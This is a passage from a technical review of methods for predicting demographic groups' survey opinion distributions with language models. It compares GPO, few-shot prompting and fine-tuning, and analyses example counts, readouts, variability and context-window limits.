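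There are also far fewer groups than users to learn from. Bose and colleagues learned LoRe's base functions for PRISM from 643 people, while Zhao and colleagues had at most about 11 countries for training. PReF gained little from using more than six base functions, but even six would leave fewer than two countries per function if there were only 11 countries.

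## What direct comparisons found as examples were added

Only experiments can show whether a dozen training groups are enough for a preference module. In the comparison that framed the question, Zhao and colleagues tested GPO against the two kinds of prompting, the two per-group methods, and in-context fine-tuning, all on the same survey data. For one country, they also varied the number of examples. Their two language models were small for 2023 and are now long obsolete, so the scores are outdated, but later papers still cite the ranking of the methods.

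### Results with 15 or 20 examples

The study used Alpaca 7B, tuned on 52,000 instructions with responses, and the chat version of Llama 2 13B, tuned on over a million human preferences. Every method that learned from a group's answers received the same number of context examples, 15 with Alpaca and 20 with Llama 2. Meta-training used 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups, which left roughly 13, 9 or 4 US groups and 8, 6 or 3 countries for testing. Prompting and per-group training don't need other groups' data, but Zhao and colleagues scored them on the same held-out groups. They averaged the results over the three splits and three random seeds.

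On the US groups, GPO performed best, followed by in-context fine-tuning. Per-group supervised fine-tuning did better than persona prompting, few-shot prompting and the per-group reward model. Persona prompting improved on the unadapted model, but few-shot prompting did much worse than the unadapted model. The researchers tried three ways of describing the group for persona prompting and reported the best one, but they tried only one format for few-shot prompting.

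The results for countries were similar, except that in-context fine-tuning ranked second with Llama 2 but third with Alpaca. Per-group fine-tuning must have ranked second with Alpaca, since it beat the prompts and the reward model. So training on other countries first didn't always help a language model more than training on the target country's 15 examples alone.

On average, GPO outperformed the next-best method by 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. In-context fine-tuning took far longer to train than GPO and scored lower.

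The percentages are a poor guide to how much GPO improved the predictions. With Alpaca, its scores averaged 0.931 on the US groups and 0.806 in the test that probably used the countries. If the leads are relative, each amounts to about 0.06. A gain of that size would cut the distance to a perfect score of 1 nearly in half for the US groups, from about 0.13 to 0.07, and by a quarter for the countries, from about 0.26 to 0.19. The improvement was therefore smaller for the countries, even though the percentage was larger. These estimates are rough because they apply leads averaged over both models to Alpaca alone. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the leads, as the standard deviation of GPO's scores with Alpaca was only 0.003 to 0.015.

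### The curve for Nigeria

Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 13B with increasing numbers of Nigerian survey results. GPO's score rose with fewer than ten examples. Few-shot prompting also improved, but it levelled off and its results varied more between runs. In-context fine-tuning scored above few-shot prompting and below GPO throughout. Scores for per-group fine-tuning and the reward model rose slowly. Zhao and colleagues write on their project page that GPO achieves higher scores with fewer examples.

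These comparisons don't report how many examples any method needs to overtake few-shot prompting, but a method that was already ahead with 15 or 20 examples needed at most that many.

| Method | Score relative to few-shot prompting, average over groups | Curve for Nigeria | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Higher | Rose with fewer than 10 examples | At most 15 (Alpaca) or 20 (Llama 2) on average; probably below 10 for Nigeria |
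| In-context fine-tuning | Higher | Stayed above few-shot prompting | At most 15 or 20 on average; possibly the smallest number tested for Nigeria |
| Per-group supervised fine-tuning | Higher | Rose slowly | At most 15 or 20 on average; not stated for Nigeria |
| Per-group reward model | Not stated | Rose slowly | Not stated |

The result for per-group fine-tuning is surprising with so few examples. It looks less impressive once we know how badly few-shot prompting did.

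### Why examples seemed both to hurt and to help

On average, the models predicted US groups worse with 15 or 20 examples in the prompt than with no information about the group. For Nigeria, though, few-shot prompting improved as the number of examples grew. Both can be true because the averages compare prompts with and without examples, while the Nigerian curve compares prompts with different numbers of examples.

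Suppose a model scores 0.70 with no examples, 0.60 with two and 0.66 with 20 (these numbers are invented). Switching to the few-shot format lowers the score by 0.10, and the additional examples recover only 0.06 of that, so the model still does better with no examples.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the format was unlike anything in the models' training data. Each example in the prompt lists the percentage for every option, but the final instruction is to select one option as if the model were a member of the group. They don't say whether more examples ever raised the Nigerian score above the unprompted model's.

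The averages also imply that few-shot prompting did worse on the US groups than a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share and needs no examples. Without a prompt about the group, Alpaca scored about the same as the uniform guess and Llama 2 scored lower. Few-shot prompting scored significantly lower than either unprompted model.

The model fine-tuned for each group could therefore have overtaken few-shot prompting at 15 or 20 examples simply by spreading its probabilities more evenly, without learning much about the group. GPO's result is harder to explain this way because GPO also beat the uniform guess and every other method by a wide margin.

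### Predicting individual users

Zhao and colleagues also tested the methods on individual users. They randomly picked 100 people from each of 15 Pew surveys, each on a different topic, and took every person's answers to 30 questions on that topic. Twelve of the answers (40%) served as context examples, and the methods predicted the other 18. The researchers trained GPO and in-context fine-tuning on 40% of the people (about 600) and kept the other 60% (about 900) for testing. The language model was Alpaca 7B.

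The persona prompt listed up to nine facts about the person, including age, income, religion, region, race and political ideology. GPO predicted people's choices more accurately than the other methods across the 15 topics. The two methods that train separately on each person were tested only on the survey on guns.

This test is easier than predicting unrelated opinions, because 12 of a person's answers about guns reveal a lot about their other answers on the topic. The number of examples was fixed at 12, so we can't tell from this test how accuracy changes as a user answers more questions. If the researchers divided each survey separately, the accuracy figure for one topic rests on 60 people and 1,080 predictions. That gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person's answers are related. A small lead on one topic is therefore weak evidence, and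 a consistent lead across all 15 is stronger.

### Limits of the 2023 comparison

The Nigerian curve covers one country and one language model. Nigeria may also be unusual, because Mahbub and colleagues found that a model's own knowledge helped with most countries but not significantly with Nigeria. Examples may matter less for a country that the model already knows well, and the crossing points could differ there.

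Three runs are also too few to measure variability. At any one number of examples, the standard deviation of one method's scores would have to be more than six times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. A wider spread at many different numbers of examples would be stronger evidence, although those results may all come from the same three seeds. The evidence that few-shot prompting varied more is therefore weaker than the evidence that it scored lower.

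The researchers were testing their own method, and some of their choices put few-shot prompting at a disadvantage. They tried three learning rates for the methods that trained the language model, but describe no comparable search for a few-shot prompt. They also took the prompted models' answers from next-token probabilities. If an option's letter was not among the model's 200 most likely tokens, they gave it the lowest score of those 200. GPO doesn't depend on these probabilities. They never asked the prompted models to write percentages, a method that worked much better for Meister and colleagues.

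GPO and in-context fine-tuning had another advantage, which is that they had probably trained on other groups' answers to the test questions. Zhao and colleagues describe dividing the groups into training and test sets, but they don't describe dividing the questions. If the questions weren't divided, GPO predicted Nigerians' views on a question after training on several other countries' answers to it. The prompted models and the per-group methods didn't have those answers. The study doesn't include a baseline that predicts each Nigerian result from the average of the training countries' answers, which would have been a useful check.

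A comparison with the later study by Suh and colleagues suggests that this could matter a lot. They used the same 22 US groups and about 500 OpinionQA questions, but kept those questions out of training. Their best model, a Llama 3 70B trained on survey data, had a distance of 0.094 when given only the group's name. GPO's scores with Alpaca 7B correspond to distances of 0.054 to 0.080, assuming both studies normalised the distance in the same way, as the size of Suh and colleagues' figures suggests. GPO thus appears to outperform a language model ten times the size of its own. The 15 examples could account for some of the difference, but so could other groups' answers to the test questions, and neither study separates the two effects.

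Someone predicting Nigeria's results in an established international survey can usually get other countries' answers, so using them is reasonable. If the survey asks new questions, nobody has answered them yet, and the 2023 results may overstate how well GPO would do.

### GPO in other researchers' hands

No later study appears to repeat the whole comparison. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) reran the preference module with Alpaca 7B embeddings on the same countries, using 60% of them for training and four random seeds. (Tianyu Zhao is not the Zhao who led the GPO study.) They wanted to know whether countries could train a module together without sharing their data. Each country trains its own copy and sends the weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result.

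This version scored about 4% higher than ordinary GPO training on unseen countries. It also converged after 634 rounds of communication, while the ordinary version took 1,180 passes through the data. Srewa and colleagues describe this as 46% faster, but that figure doesn't measure the amount of training. Each round includes six passes through a country's data, so 634 rounds amount to about 3,800 passes.

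The rerun shows that another team can train the module and apply it to new countries. It can't confirm GPO's lead, because it has no prompting or fine-tuning baseline and doesn't vary the number of examples. Changing only the training procedure produced the 4% gain, which is about half of GPO's original 8.4% lead on countries, so that lead could shrink considerably if researchers put the same effort into improving the other methods.

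Two other teams have used GPO as a baseline, with less favourable results. GPO barely beat a shared reward model in Oh and colleagues' test on countries, and only equalled one in Cai and colleagues' test on users. Both teams were promoting their own methods, so they had little reason to optimise GPO, just as its inventors had little reason to optimise few-shot prompting. Predicting chat ratings is also a different task from the one GPO was first tested on.

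In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) build on the 2023 ranking without testing it. They train newer small models, including Llama 3.2 3B, to suit many groups at once, using data from both surveys, and cite the 2023 study for the claim that prompting brings only marginal gains. Their targets are predictions from a GPO-type module, which they call a proxy for the true distributions. A model that reproduces the module's errors about a group would still get a high score, so these results can't show whether the module predicts groups' opinions well.

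### Later tests of prompting and fine-tuning

Later studies test parts of the ranking, and they disagree most about whether examples in a prompt help more than the group's name. On OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues found that five examples did worse than the name alone for all four of their pretrained models, in line with the 2023 study. But this compares the examples with the best of three ways of naming the group, the same three that Zhao and colleagues used. The examples did better than the worst wording for three of the four models. For Llama 3 70B, the three wordings gave distances of 0.138, 0.143 and 0.209, while five examples gave 0.166.

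Meister and colleagues, whose models wrote out percentages, found the opposite, as did Mahbub and colleagues. Few-shot prompting's low ranking in 2023 therefore depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and how researchers obtain the predicted shares.

In-context fine-tuning's lead over prompting in 2023 may partly reflect the fact that both prompted models were instruction-tuned. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning can also harm calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for instance, answers given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than the pretrained versions in all ten cases, while Spectrum-tuned models had the best calibration in 9 of 15 cases. The alignment score penalises overconfident predictions, so instruction tuning could have lowered the prompted models' scores in 2023.

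Comparisons of prompting with ordinary supervised fine-tuning have given mixed results. In *A-IPO*, Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested both on an extended version of GlobalOpinionQA, using two small open models, GPT-2 Large (from 2019) and Pythia 2.8B. They measured the quality of replies, not the accuracy of predicted shares. The table gives the win rate, which is based on comparisons between replies.

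| Model | No examples | Three examples in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 41.3 | 43.5 | 36.8 | 48.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.4 | 29.3 | 35.1 | 44.2 |

Adding three examples to the prompt improved both models on all four measures for this dataset. It also beat supervised fine-tuning on three of the four measures for GPT-2 Large, but on none for Pythia. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones, did better than prompting and supervised fine-tuning on every measure. Wang and colleagues didn't limit training to the three examples in the prompt, so their results can't be used to locate a crossing point. The results do show that whether prompting or supervised fine-tuning works better can depend on the model, even on the same data.

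A more elaborate prompting method can also reverse the order, as Wu and colleagues' averaging over many personas did with most of their models.

Whether prompting or fine-tuning is more accurate can also depend on what the researcher wants to predict. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, used language models to predict the results of a new survey of local residents before it took place. Prompting without examples was as accurate as fine-tuning for most quantities, including which questions would get high or low average answers and how groups would differ. Fine-tuning was better at predicting which questions would divide people most, with rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.43 between the two fine-tuned models' predictions and the real results.

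For differences between ideological groups, the two fine-tuned models performed very differently, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.54. The simulated respondents in general also did worst on these differences. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.08 with the real differences, compared with 0.88 for differences between residents of different jurisdictions. A researcher who needs to rank questions may therefore gain little from training. The alignment score depends on the spread of answers as well as the average, so it favours fine-tuning more than a simple ranking would.

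None of these studies extends the Nigerian curve to hundreds of examples, where methods that improve slowly might catch up. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they varied the number of survey respondents and compared only methods of fine-tuning. They conclude that simulation helps most with medium-sized surveys, where real data are limited but not extremely scarce. Once the training set was large enough, the differences between methods became marginal. If this also holds when the examples are whole questions, the choice of training method matters much less for groups with many recorded answers than for groups with few.

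## Why few-shot prompting levels off and varies

In the Nigerian test, few-shot prompting stopped improving with more examples, and its results varied more between runs than other methods' results did. If all prompting behaves this way, a researcher with 50 Nigerian results has to train something to use most of them. If the plateau came from the models or scoring of 2023, prompting might keep improving with a newer model or a different scoring method, which would change the number of examples at which training overtakes it.

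Few-shot prompting may level off and vary for five reasons, and several could apply at once. The examples may repeat the same information. Instruction tuning may have given the models response tendencies that examples barely change. The method used to extract the models' answers may miss information the models contain. The researchers may have chosen unhelpful questions as examples, or sampling error in the survey may limit the score any method can reach.

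### Longer prompts on other tasks

Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, gave Llama 3.1 8B far longer prompts than any opinion study has used. The model had to sort bank customers' queries into 77 classes. Accuracy rose until the prompt held about 50 to 70 examples per class, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total, and then levelled off. This plateau appears only at the end of the tested range, because 5,390 examples reached the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. When the researchers drew examples at random without balancing the classes, accuracy still rose from 80.8% to 82.3% between the two largest prompt sizes. That 1.5-point rise is smaller than the 2 to 3% by which results varied between shuffles of the examples, so it's unclear whether accuracy had levelled off.

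The number of examples at which performance levels off depends on the task. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on school science questions jumped from 38.8% to 93.7% with four examples and was still 93.5% with 32. The model evidently already contained the relevant science, and the examples only had to demonstrate how to answer. On a reading comprehension test, the score kept rising, from 10.8 with no examples to 13.1 with four and 15.8 with 32. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy peaked at 51.9% with four examples and fell to 48.8% with 32.

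Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, increased the number of randomly chosen examples in Qwen2.5-72B's prompt from 128 to 1,024. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 52.7% on a task that turns requests into code-like commands, and from 36.7% to 42.1% on one that breaks questions into steps. On two tasks with fixed answer options, it fell from 61.6% to 55.1% and from 86.6% to 77.6%. Prompting therefore does not always level off early, but survey questions have fixed options, like the two tasks where accuracy fell.

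Adding just a few examples can also have erratic effects. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. The table gives F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
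| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The best number of examples was zero, two or eight, depending on the model. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were not statistically significant with 200 articles. Llama 3.3 70B got much worse with two examples and then partly recovered, a pattern the 2023 results also suggest for opinions. Dwivedi and Soni propose that a few examples disrupt a strong model and that more restore the expected format. A simpler possibility is that performance depended on which topics the examples covered, which changed along with the number of examples. One, two or three examples left at least one of the four topics without an example.

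None of these tasks involve opinions, and their numbers don't apply to surveys, though the shapes of the curves might. A bank query has one correct class, but a survey result is a distribution of answers, and surveys have no equivalent of "examples per class". The 5,390 bank examples are also more than twice the number of questions in GlobalOpinionQA.

### Redundant examples

Two survey results on religious belief reveal less about Nigeria than one on belief and one on trade. If examples overlap, each new one should help less, however well a method uses it. Suppose that, across countries, each answer in the prompt has a correlation of r with the answer to be predicted and ρ with every other answer in the prompt. The best linear prediction from m examples then explains this fraction of the differences between countries:

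R² = m r² / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

With r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4 (invented values), one example explains 25% of the differences, five explain 48%, ten explain 54% and twenty explain 58%. No number of examples can explain more than 62.5%. So it would be normal for even an ideal method to level off after ten or twenty examples.

Redundancy among the examples would make every method level off, but it doesn't explain why prompting leveled off at a lower score than the others. In-context fine-tuning used the same prompt format and scored higher, which suggests that the unadapted model didn't use all the information in the prompt. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the fine-tuned model had also been trained on other countries' answers.

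Upasani and colleagues suggest that redundant examples caused their plateau. In their account, attention blends the examples into a weighted average, which hardly changes once the model has recognised the task. They didn't test this directly. However, when they chose the examples in each class most similar to the query, accuracy fell from 83.4% with one example per class to 67.4% with 70. Redundancy alone should leave accuracy flat, so a long prompt must also do some harm. They suggest that examples in a very long prompt compete for the model's attention.

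### Habits from instruction tuning

Both models in the 2023 study were instruction-tuned. Zhao and colleagues suspect that safety training made Llama 2 favour the least harmful answer, which could explain why it did worse than a uniform guess even without examples. If biases like this cause the plateau, the pretrained version of the same model should score higher with the same examples.

Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning often weakens a model's response to new information, which supports this explanation. In sorting bank queries, however, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B did much better than the pretrained one. It scored 80.8% with 50 examples per class and 82.3% with 70, compared with 33.9% and 35.9% for the pretrained version. The results can both be right, because sorting queries depends on following instructions, whereas predicting a group's opinions requires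 a model to set aside its own default answers. Both versions also improved by similar amounts between 50 and 70 examples, so in that range tuning affected the scores far more than it affected the gain from adding examples.

A strong habit should also produce a curve that starts low and keeps rising. If the habit counts for as much as 100 examples, 10 real examples would move the prediction 10/110, or 9%, of the way towards the evidence, 20 would move it 17% and 100 would move it 50%. Instruction tuning therefore explains a low score better than it explains an early plateau, unless the test stopped too soon to distinguish a slow rise from none.

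### The prompt and readout of 2023

The few-shot prompt in the 2023 study showed percentages to the model, such as "A: 25%, B: 35%, C: 40%", but asked it to select one option. The researchers apparently used the probabilities of the option letters as the predicted shares, so they scored a single choice as if it were a set of percentages.

Suppose a model has worked out that a group's shares are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If it must select one option, the most popular is a sensible choice, and it may give that letter a probability close to 1. Scored as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, this answer gets 0.371, while a uniform guess that uses no knowledge of the group gets 0.799. More examples would raise the model's score only until it found the most popular answer. If a different set of examples led it to choose the second most popular answer, its score would fall to 0.298. Using the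 probabilities of the answer letters as the model's estimate of the group's opinions can therefore produce both a low plateau and a wide spread between runs.

In-context fine-tuning also used letters, but its training made the probability of each letter match the share of people who chose it. Some of its lead over prompting may come from this. The effect can be large, since written percentages cut GPT-4's error by more than half in Meister and colleagues' comparison of readouts. However, asking for a single choice was common practice. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), which compares the two approaches on political questions, calls it "broadly-utilized" and a direct request for the distribution uncommon.

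The prompt also didn't name the group, calling it only "a specific demographic group". This kept the comparison with GPO fair, because GPO didn't receive the name either. But a researcher prompting a model with ten results from Nigeria would normally mention Nigeria, as Meister and colleagues' few-shot prompts did for their groups. The baseline therefore measured how well a model can infer the views of an unnamed group, which is a harder task.

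Dwivedi and Soni show that the program used to extract answers from a model's replies can change how scores appear to vary with the number of examples. Their first program for extracting the topic from Llama 3.3 70B's replies failed on 19.5% of them with no examples and on 76% with five. With five examples, the F1 score was 0.256 using this program and 0.785 using a corrected one. The correction also moved the lowest score from five examples to two. Their explanation for the failures is doubtful, because the code they print for the first program would have found the topic in the sample reply they give. Even so, extraction errors that become more common as the prompt gets longer can look like a limit on what the model learns.

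Written percentages don't guarantee that examples will help, as Suh and colleagues' results with pretrained models show.

### The choice of examples

If unhelpful examples hold prompting back, a better set of the same size should score higher. Zhang and colleagues show that this can happen on other tasks. They train a short sequence of artificial tokens to stand in for a prompt, then pick the examples whose combined effect on that training is closest to the effect of the whole dataset. With 128 examples, average accuracy over nine tasks was 58.9% with their selection and 54.0% with random examples for Llama 3 70B, and 58.1% and 53.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. Some other selection methods did much worse than random. With 1,024 examples, the advantage usually shrank, in one task from 15.7 percentage points to 3.9, perhaps because a large random set already covers most of what the model needs.

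Similarity to the query matters most when there are few examples. Upasani and colleagues got their best result from the 77 examples most similar to each query. As the number grew, performance with similar examples declined, while random examples held up better because they were more varied. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two Gemini models with up to 200 examples. When the models sorted questions into 50 types, accuracy with similar examples barely changed after 50 examples, while accuracy with random ones kept rising. Selecting by similarity adds the most useful examples first, which can itself cause an early plateau.

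Another of their experiments is closer to the Nigerian case because it had only 100 examples for each of three reasoning tasks. The researchers replaced some of these with repeats of the ones most similar to the new question. This raised accuracy by about 3 to 6%, even though the prompt contained fewer distinct examples. They tried several mixtures on just 150 test items per task, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

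*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) reports that accuracy in simulating answers to a travel survey varied with the balance of answers in the examples, and recommends equal numbers of each answer. This is hard to reconcile with Upasani and colleagues' finding that unbalanced sets of examples did better than balanced ones. Neither rule applies directly to a prompt that shows whole distributions. The closest risk is that several one-sided results in a row lead the model to predict another.

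Choosing better examples also requires more data. Zhang and colleagues chose from 600 to 50,000 labelled examples per task. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, search for good sets of examples with up to 87% fewer model calls than earlier methods. They test only some of the candidate sets and use a linear model to estimate how well the others would do, but the tests still require separate questions with known answers. Someone with ten Nigerian results has almost nothing to choose from and no spare answers for testing.

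### Noise in the survey data

Survey percentages contain sampling error, so even a perfect forecast of the population would miss them slightly. If this error caused the plateau, all methods should level off at about the same score, close to the limit. For a question with four options and a simple random sample of n people, the typical Jensen-Shannon distance between the sample and the population is:

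JS distance ≈ √( 3 / (8 n ln 2) )

With 1,200 respondents, survey noise is about 0.02, so a perfect forecast would score around 0.98. GPO averaged only 0.806, probably on the country data, and few-shot prompting scored lower still. On the US groups in Suh and colleagues' test, resampling the respondents gave a distance of 0.031, compared with 0.166 or more for prompts with five examples. Survey noise is therefore the weakest of the five explanations for samples of this size. It would matter more for a subgroup of 100 people, where a perfect forecast would score about 0.93 on a four-option question.

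### Four sources of variation

Results can vary between runs because of the questions in the prompt, their order, the group or the random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices). Each source of variation has different consequences for someone using the method.

In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) found that whether one example beats none depends heavily on which example is used. Advice on how many to use did not always hold for other sets and orders of examples. Selecting examples that worked well in many orders gave more stable but less accurate results than selecting them at random.

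Order can matter just as much in short prompts. *OptiSeq* (2025) tried all six orders of three examples, and average accuracy varied by about 17 percentage points in text classification and about 12 in generating sequences of software commands. The best order differed between models and between test items, so no fixed order would work best for all of them. The effect seems to be smaller in long prompts. Upasani and colleagues' 2 to 3% is an upper estimate for order because, according to their appendix, the runs also varied the selection of examples. GPO avoids this variation because it ignores the order of the examples.

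Differences between countries can't explain the spread in the Nigerian curve, which covers a single country, but they do contribute to the spread in the averages over several countries. In those averages, Alpaca's scores varied noticeably even without a prompt about the group. Zhao and colleagues take this as a hint that the model matches some countries better than others.

Zhao and colleagues ran each method with three seeds but don't say what a seed changed. An unadapted model isn't trained, and it should give the same next-token probabilities each time it receives the same prompt. Its seeds must have changed the context questions, their order or the questions used for scoring. For GPO, a seed could also have changed the starting weights and the training batches, so the spread across seeds may not measure the same thing for the two methods.

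Three runs are too few to estimate either precisely. If scores follow a normal distribution and s is the standard deviation measured over n runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from s√((n − 1)/a) to s√((n − 1)/b), where a and b are the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Runs | Lower limit, as a multiple of s | Upper limit, as a multiple of s |
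|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 |

With three runs, a measured standard deviation of 0.02 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.010 to 0.126. The plateau is also uncertain, because the margin of error for an average of three runs is about 2.5 times the standard deviation, or 0.05 here. A real improvement of a few hundredths could look like a flat line, unless the same seeds moved all the points on the curve up or down together.

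### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would use 12 countries and a recent open model in both its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Researchers would set aside 200 questions for scoring. For each country, they would draw 20 random sets of 50 other questions and build prompts from the first 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 questions in each set. Every prompt would name the country.

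At 20 examples, each set would appear in ten orders. Differences between orders of the same set measure the effect of order, differences between sets measure the effect of the questions, and differences between countries measure the effect of the group. *Order Matters* (2025) offers a way to separate the effects of order and questions by comparing sets in a fixed default order, such as alphabetical, so that changing the questions doesn't also shuffle them. The design needs 3,360 prompts and about 670,000 predictions for each model version and readout. Because each set of examples stays the same for all 200 questions, the computer can process it once and reuse the result.

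| Explanation | What to change | Result expected if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant examples | Draw the questions from unrelated topics | The curve flattens later and at a higher score |
| Habits from instruction tuning | Use the pretrained version | The curve ends higher with the same examples |
| Readout | Ask for written percentages instead of a letter | The score rises with the same examples and keeps rising for longer |
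| Poor choice of examples | Choose the questions most similar to each new one | The score rises a lot with 5 examples and little with 50 |
| Survey noise | Compare two random halves of the respondents | After correction for sample size, their agreement is close to the plateau |

The last row needs a correction because two halves of a sample differ from each other about twice as much as the full sample differs from the population.

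The researchers should test both model versions (pretrained and instruction-tuned) with both readouts (answer-letter probabilities and written percentages), because instruction tuning and token probabilities may lower the score only when combined. If the pretrained version scores higher with letters but not with written percentages, tuning has changed how the model answers but not what it knows about the group. They should also fine-tune the model on data from other countries, leaving out the 200 scoring questions, and give it the same prompts. If its score keeps rising with more examples after the score of the model without fine-tuning has leveled off, the later examples still contain information that prompting alone fails to use.

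## How the context window limits the number of examples

A prompt with 50 Nigerian results would not have fit in the context window of either model in the 2023 study. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, including the instructions, the examples and the new question. Alpaca 7B has a window of 2,048 tokens, inherited from the original Llama, and Llama 2 has a window of 4,096. Fitting 15 examples into 2,048 tokens leaves at most 136 tokens for each, and 50 examples of that length would need about 6,800.

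### Which methods the window limits

Few-shot prompting puts every example in the prompt for each prediction, so the context window limits how many examples it can use. In-context fine-tuning has the same limit because it uses the same prompts, both in training and afterwards. Per-group fine-tuning and per-group reward models don't have this limit because they train on one question at a time.

GPO largely avoids the limit because its preference module receives each question-answer pair as a single token. The 2,554 questions in Zhao and colleagues' GlobalOpinionQA sample would take up about 347,000 tokens as prompt text, at 136 tokens each, but 10,216 in the module if every question had four options. The researchers chose embeddings partly because they expected the longer raw text to make the module slower and less accurate. The module still has a softer limit, because it was trained with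 at most 100 context points, enough for 25 four-option questions, and supplying many more would mean using it outside that range.

The context window rarely limits the number of examples for recent models. The table shows how many examples fit at 136 tokens each. The window sizes in the last four rows come from a list of tested models in *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

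| Model | Window (tokens) | Examples that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 2,048 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4,096 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-8B | 131,072 | 963 |
| Qwen3-235B | 262,144 | 1,927 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | 400,000 | 2,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,048,576 | 7,710 |

The largest windows could hold the whole GlobalOpinionQA sample three times. Each window can probably fit more examples than estimated, because a short question with four options and their percentages takes only about 80 tokens. Someone with 500 Nigerian results could put all of them into a prompt for any model in the last four rows.

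### Why the 2023 study stopped at 20

Zhao and colleagues write that the context window limited the number of examples in their few-shot prompts. That is plausible for Alpaca, which got 15 examples, but it doesn't explain why Llama 2 got only 20. Llama 2 splits text into tokens in the same way as Alpaca and has a window twice as large. The instructions and the new question take up space only once, so if 15 examples fitted into Alpaca's window, at least 30 of the same length should have fitted into Llama 2's.

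Memory may have limited the number of examples. In each of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers, 40 attention heads compare every token with every other. A full 4,096-token prompt produces about 27 billion comparison scores, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each if the training software stores them all. The researchers trained on one graphics card with 48 gigabytes, and the model's weights used about 13 gigabytes of that. The scores for twenty examples of 136 tokens need about 24 gigabytes, which would just about fit. Training software can also recompute the scores instead of storing them, in which case a longer prompt would have fit too.

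The training settings don't show whether memory limited the number of examples. Zhao and colleagues processed one prompt at a time during in-context fine-tuning, as people do when memory is limited. But they did the same for per-group fine-tuning, where the prompts are short, so this may have been a choice. In their released code, the user sets the number of context questions for few-shot prompting by hand.

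Whatever the reason for the limit, it affected every method, because all of them received the same number of examples. Fifteen and 20 are therefore not estimates of how many examples a method needs. Even at 80 tokens per example, fewer than 50 fit in Llama 2's context window, so the plateau in the Nigerian curve for few-shot prompting applies to a few dozen examples at most.

A prompt can also fit in the context window but be longer than any the model saw in instruction tuning. The project page *Stanford Alpaca* gives a maximum length of 512 tokens for the instruction tuning of the 7B model, which is too short for four examples of 136 tokens each. The underlying Llama model had been trained on longer text, but Alpaca's instruction tuning included nothing as long as a 15-example prompt. This may have contributed to Alpaca's poor few-shot scores.

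### How well models use long prompts

A model that can read 7,000 examples may still make poor use of them. In *Long Context, Less Focus*, Gu (2026) tested how well models pick up a user's preferences from background text of different lengths. Qwen3-235B wrote the preferences and requirements of invented users, then repeatedly extended the text, up to 256,000 tokens. The tested model received this text with a vague request, such as one for wireless module recommendations, and had to choose which of five options best reflected what the user wanted. Each wrong option had one flaw, such as a missing requirement or an invented detail.

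The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would get 20%.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 77.5 | 76.8 | 68.2 | 58.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1 | 64.2 | 57.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.4 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 49.0 |
| Mistral 123B | 51.6 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 36.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.4 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 38.4 | 38.1 |
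| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0 | 29.1 | 26.5 | 28.5 | 8.4 |

Every model did worse at 128,000 tokens than at 1,000. Gu describes the decline as steady, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by almost seven points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Nearly all the published percentages match fractions of 151 or 155 questions, which implies a margin of error of up to 8 points for each score. The three best models dropped by 17 to 21 points, which is too much to be chance, though Qwen3-235B's 10-point drop could be. Llama 3.3 70B's final score is well below guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer when the text filled its window.

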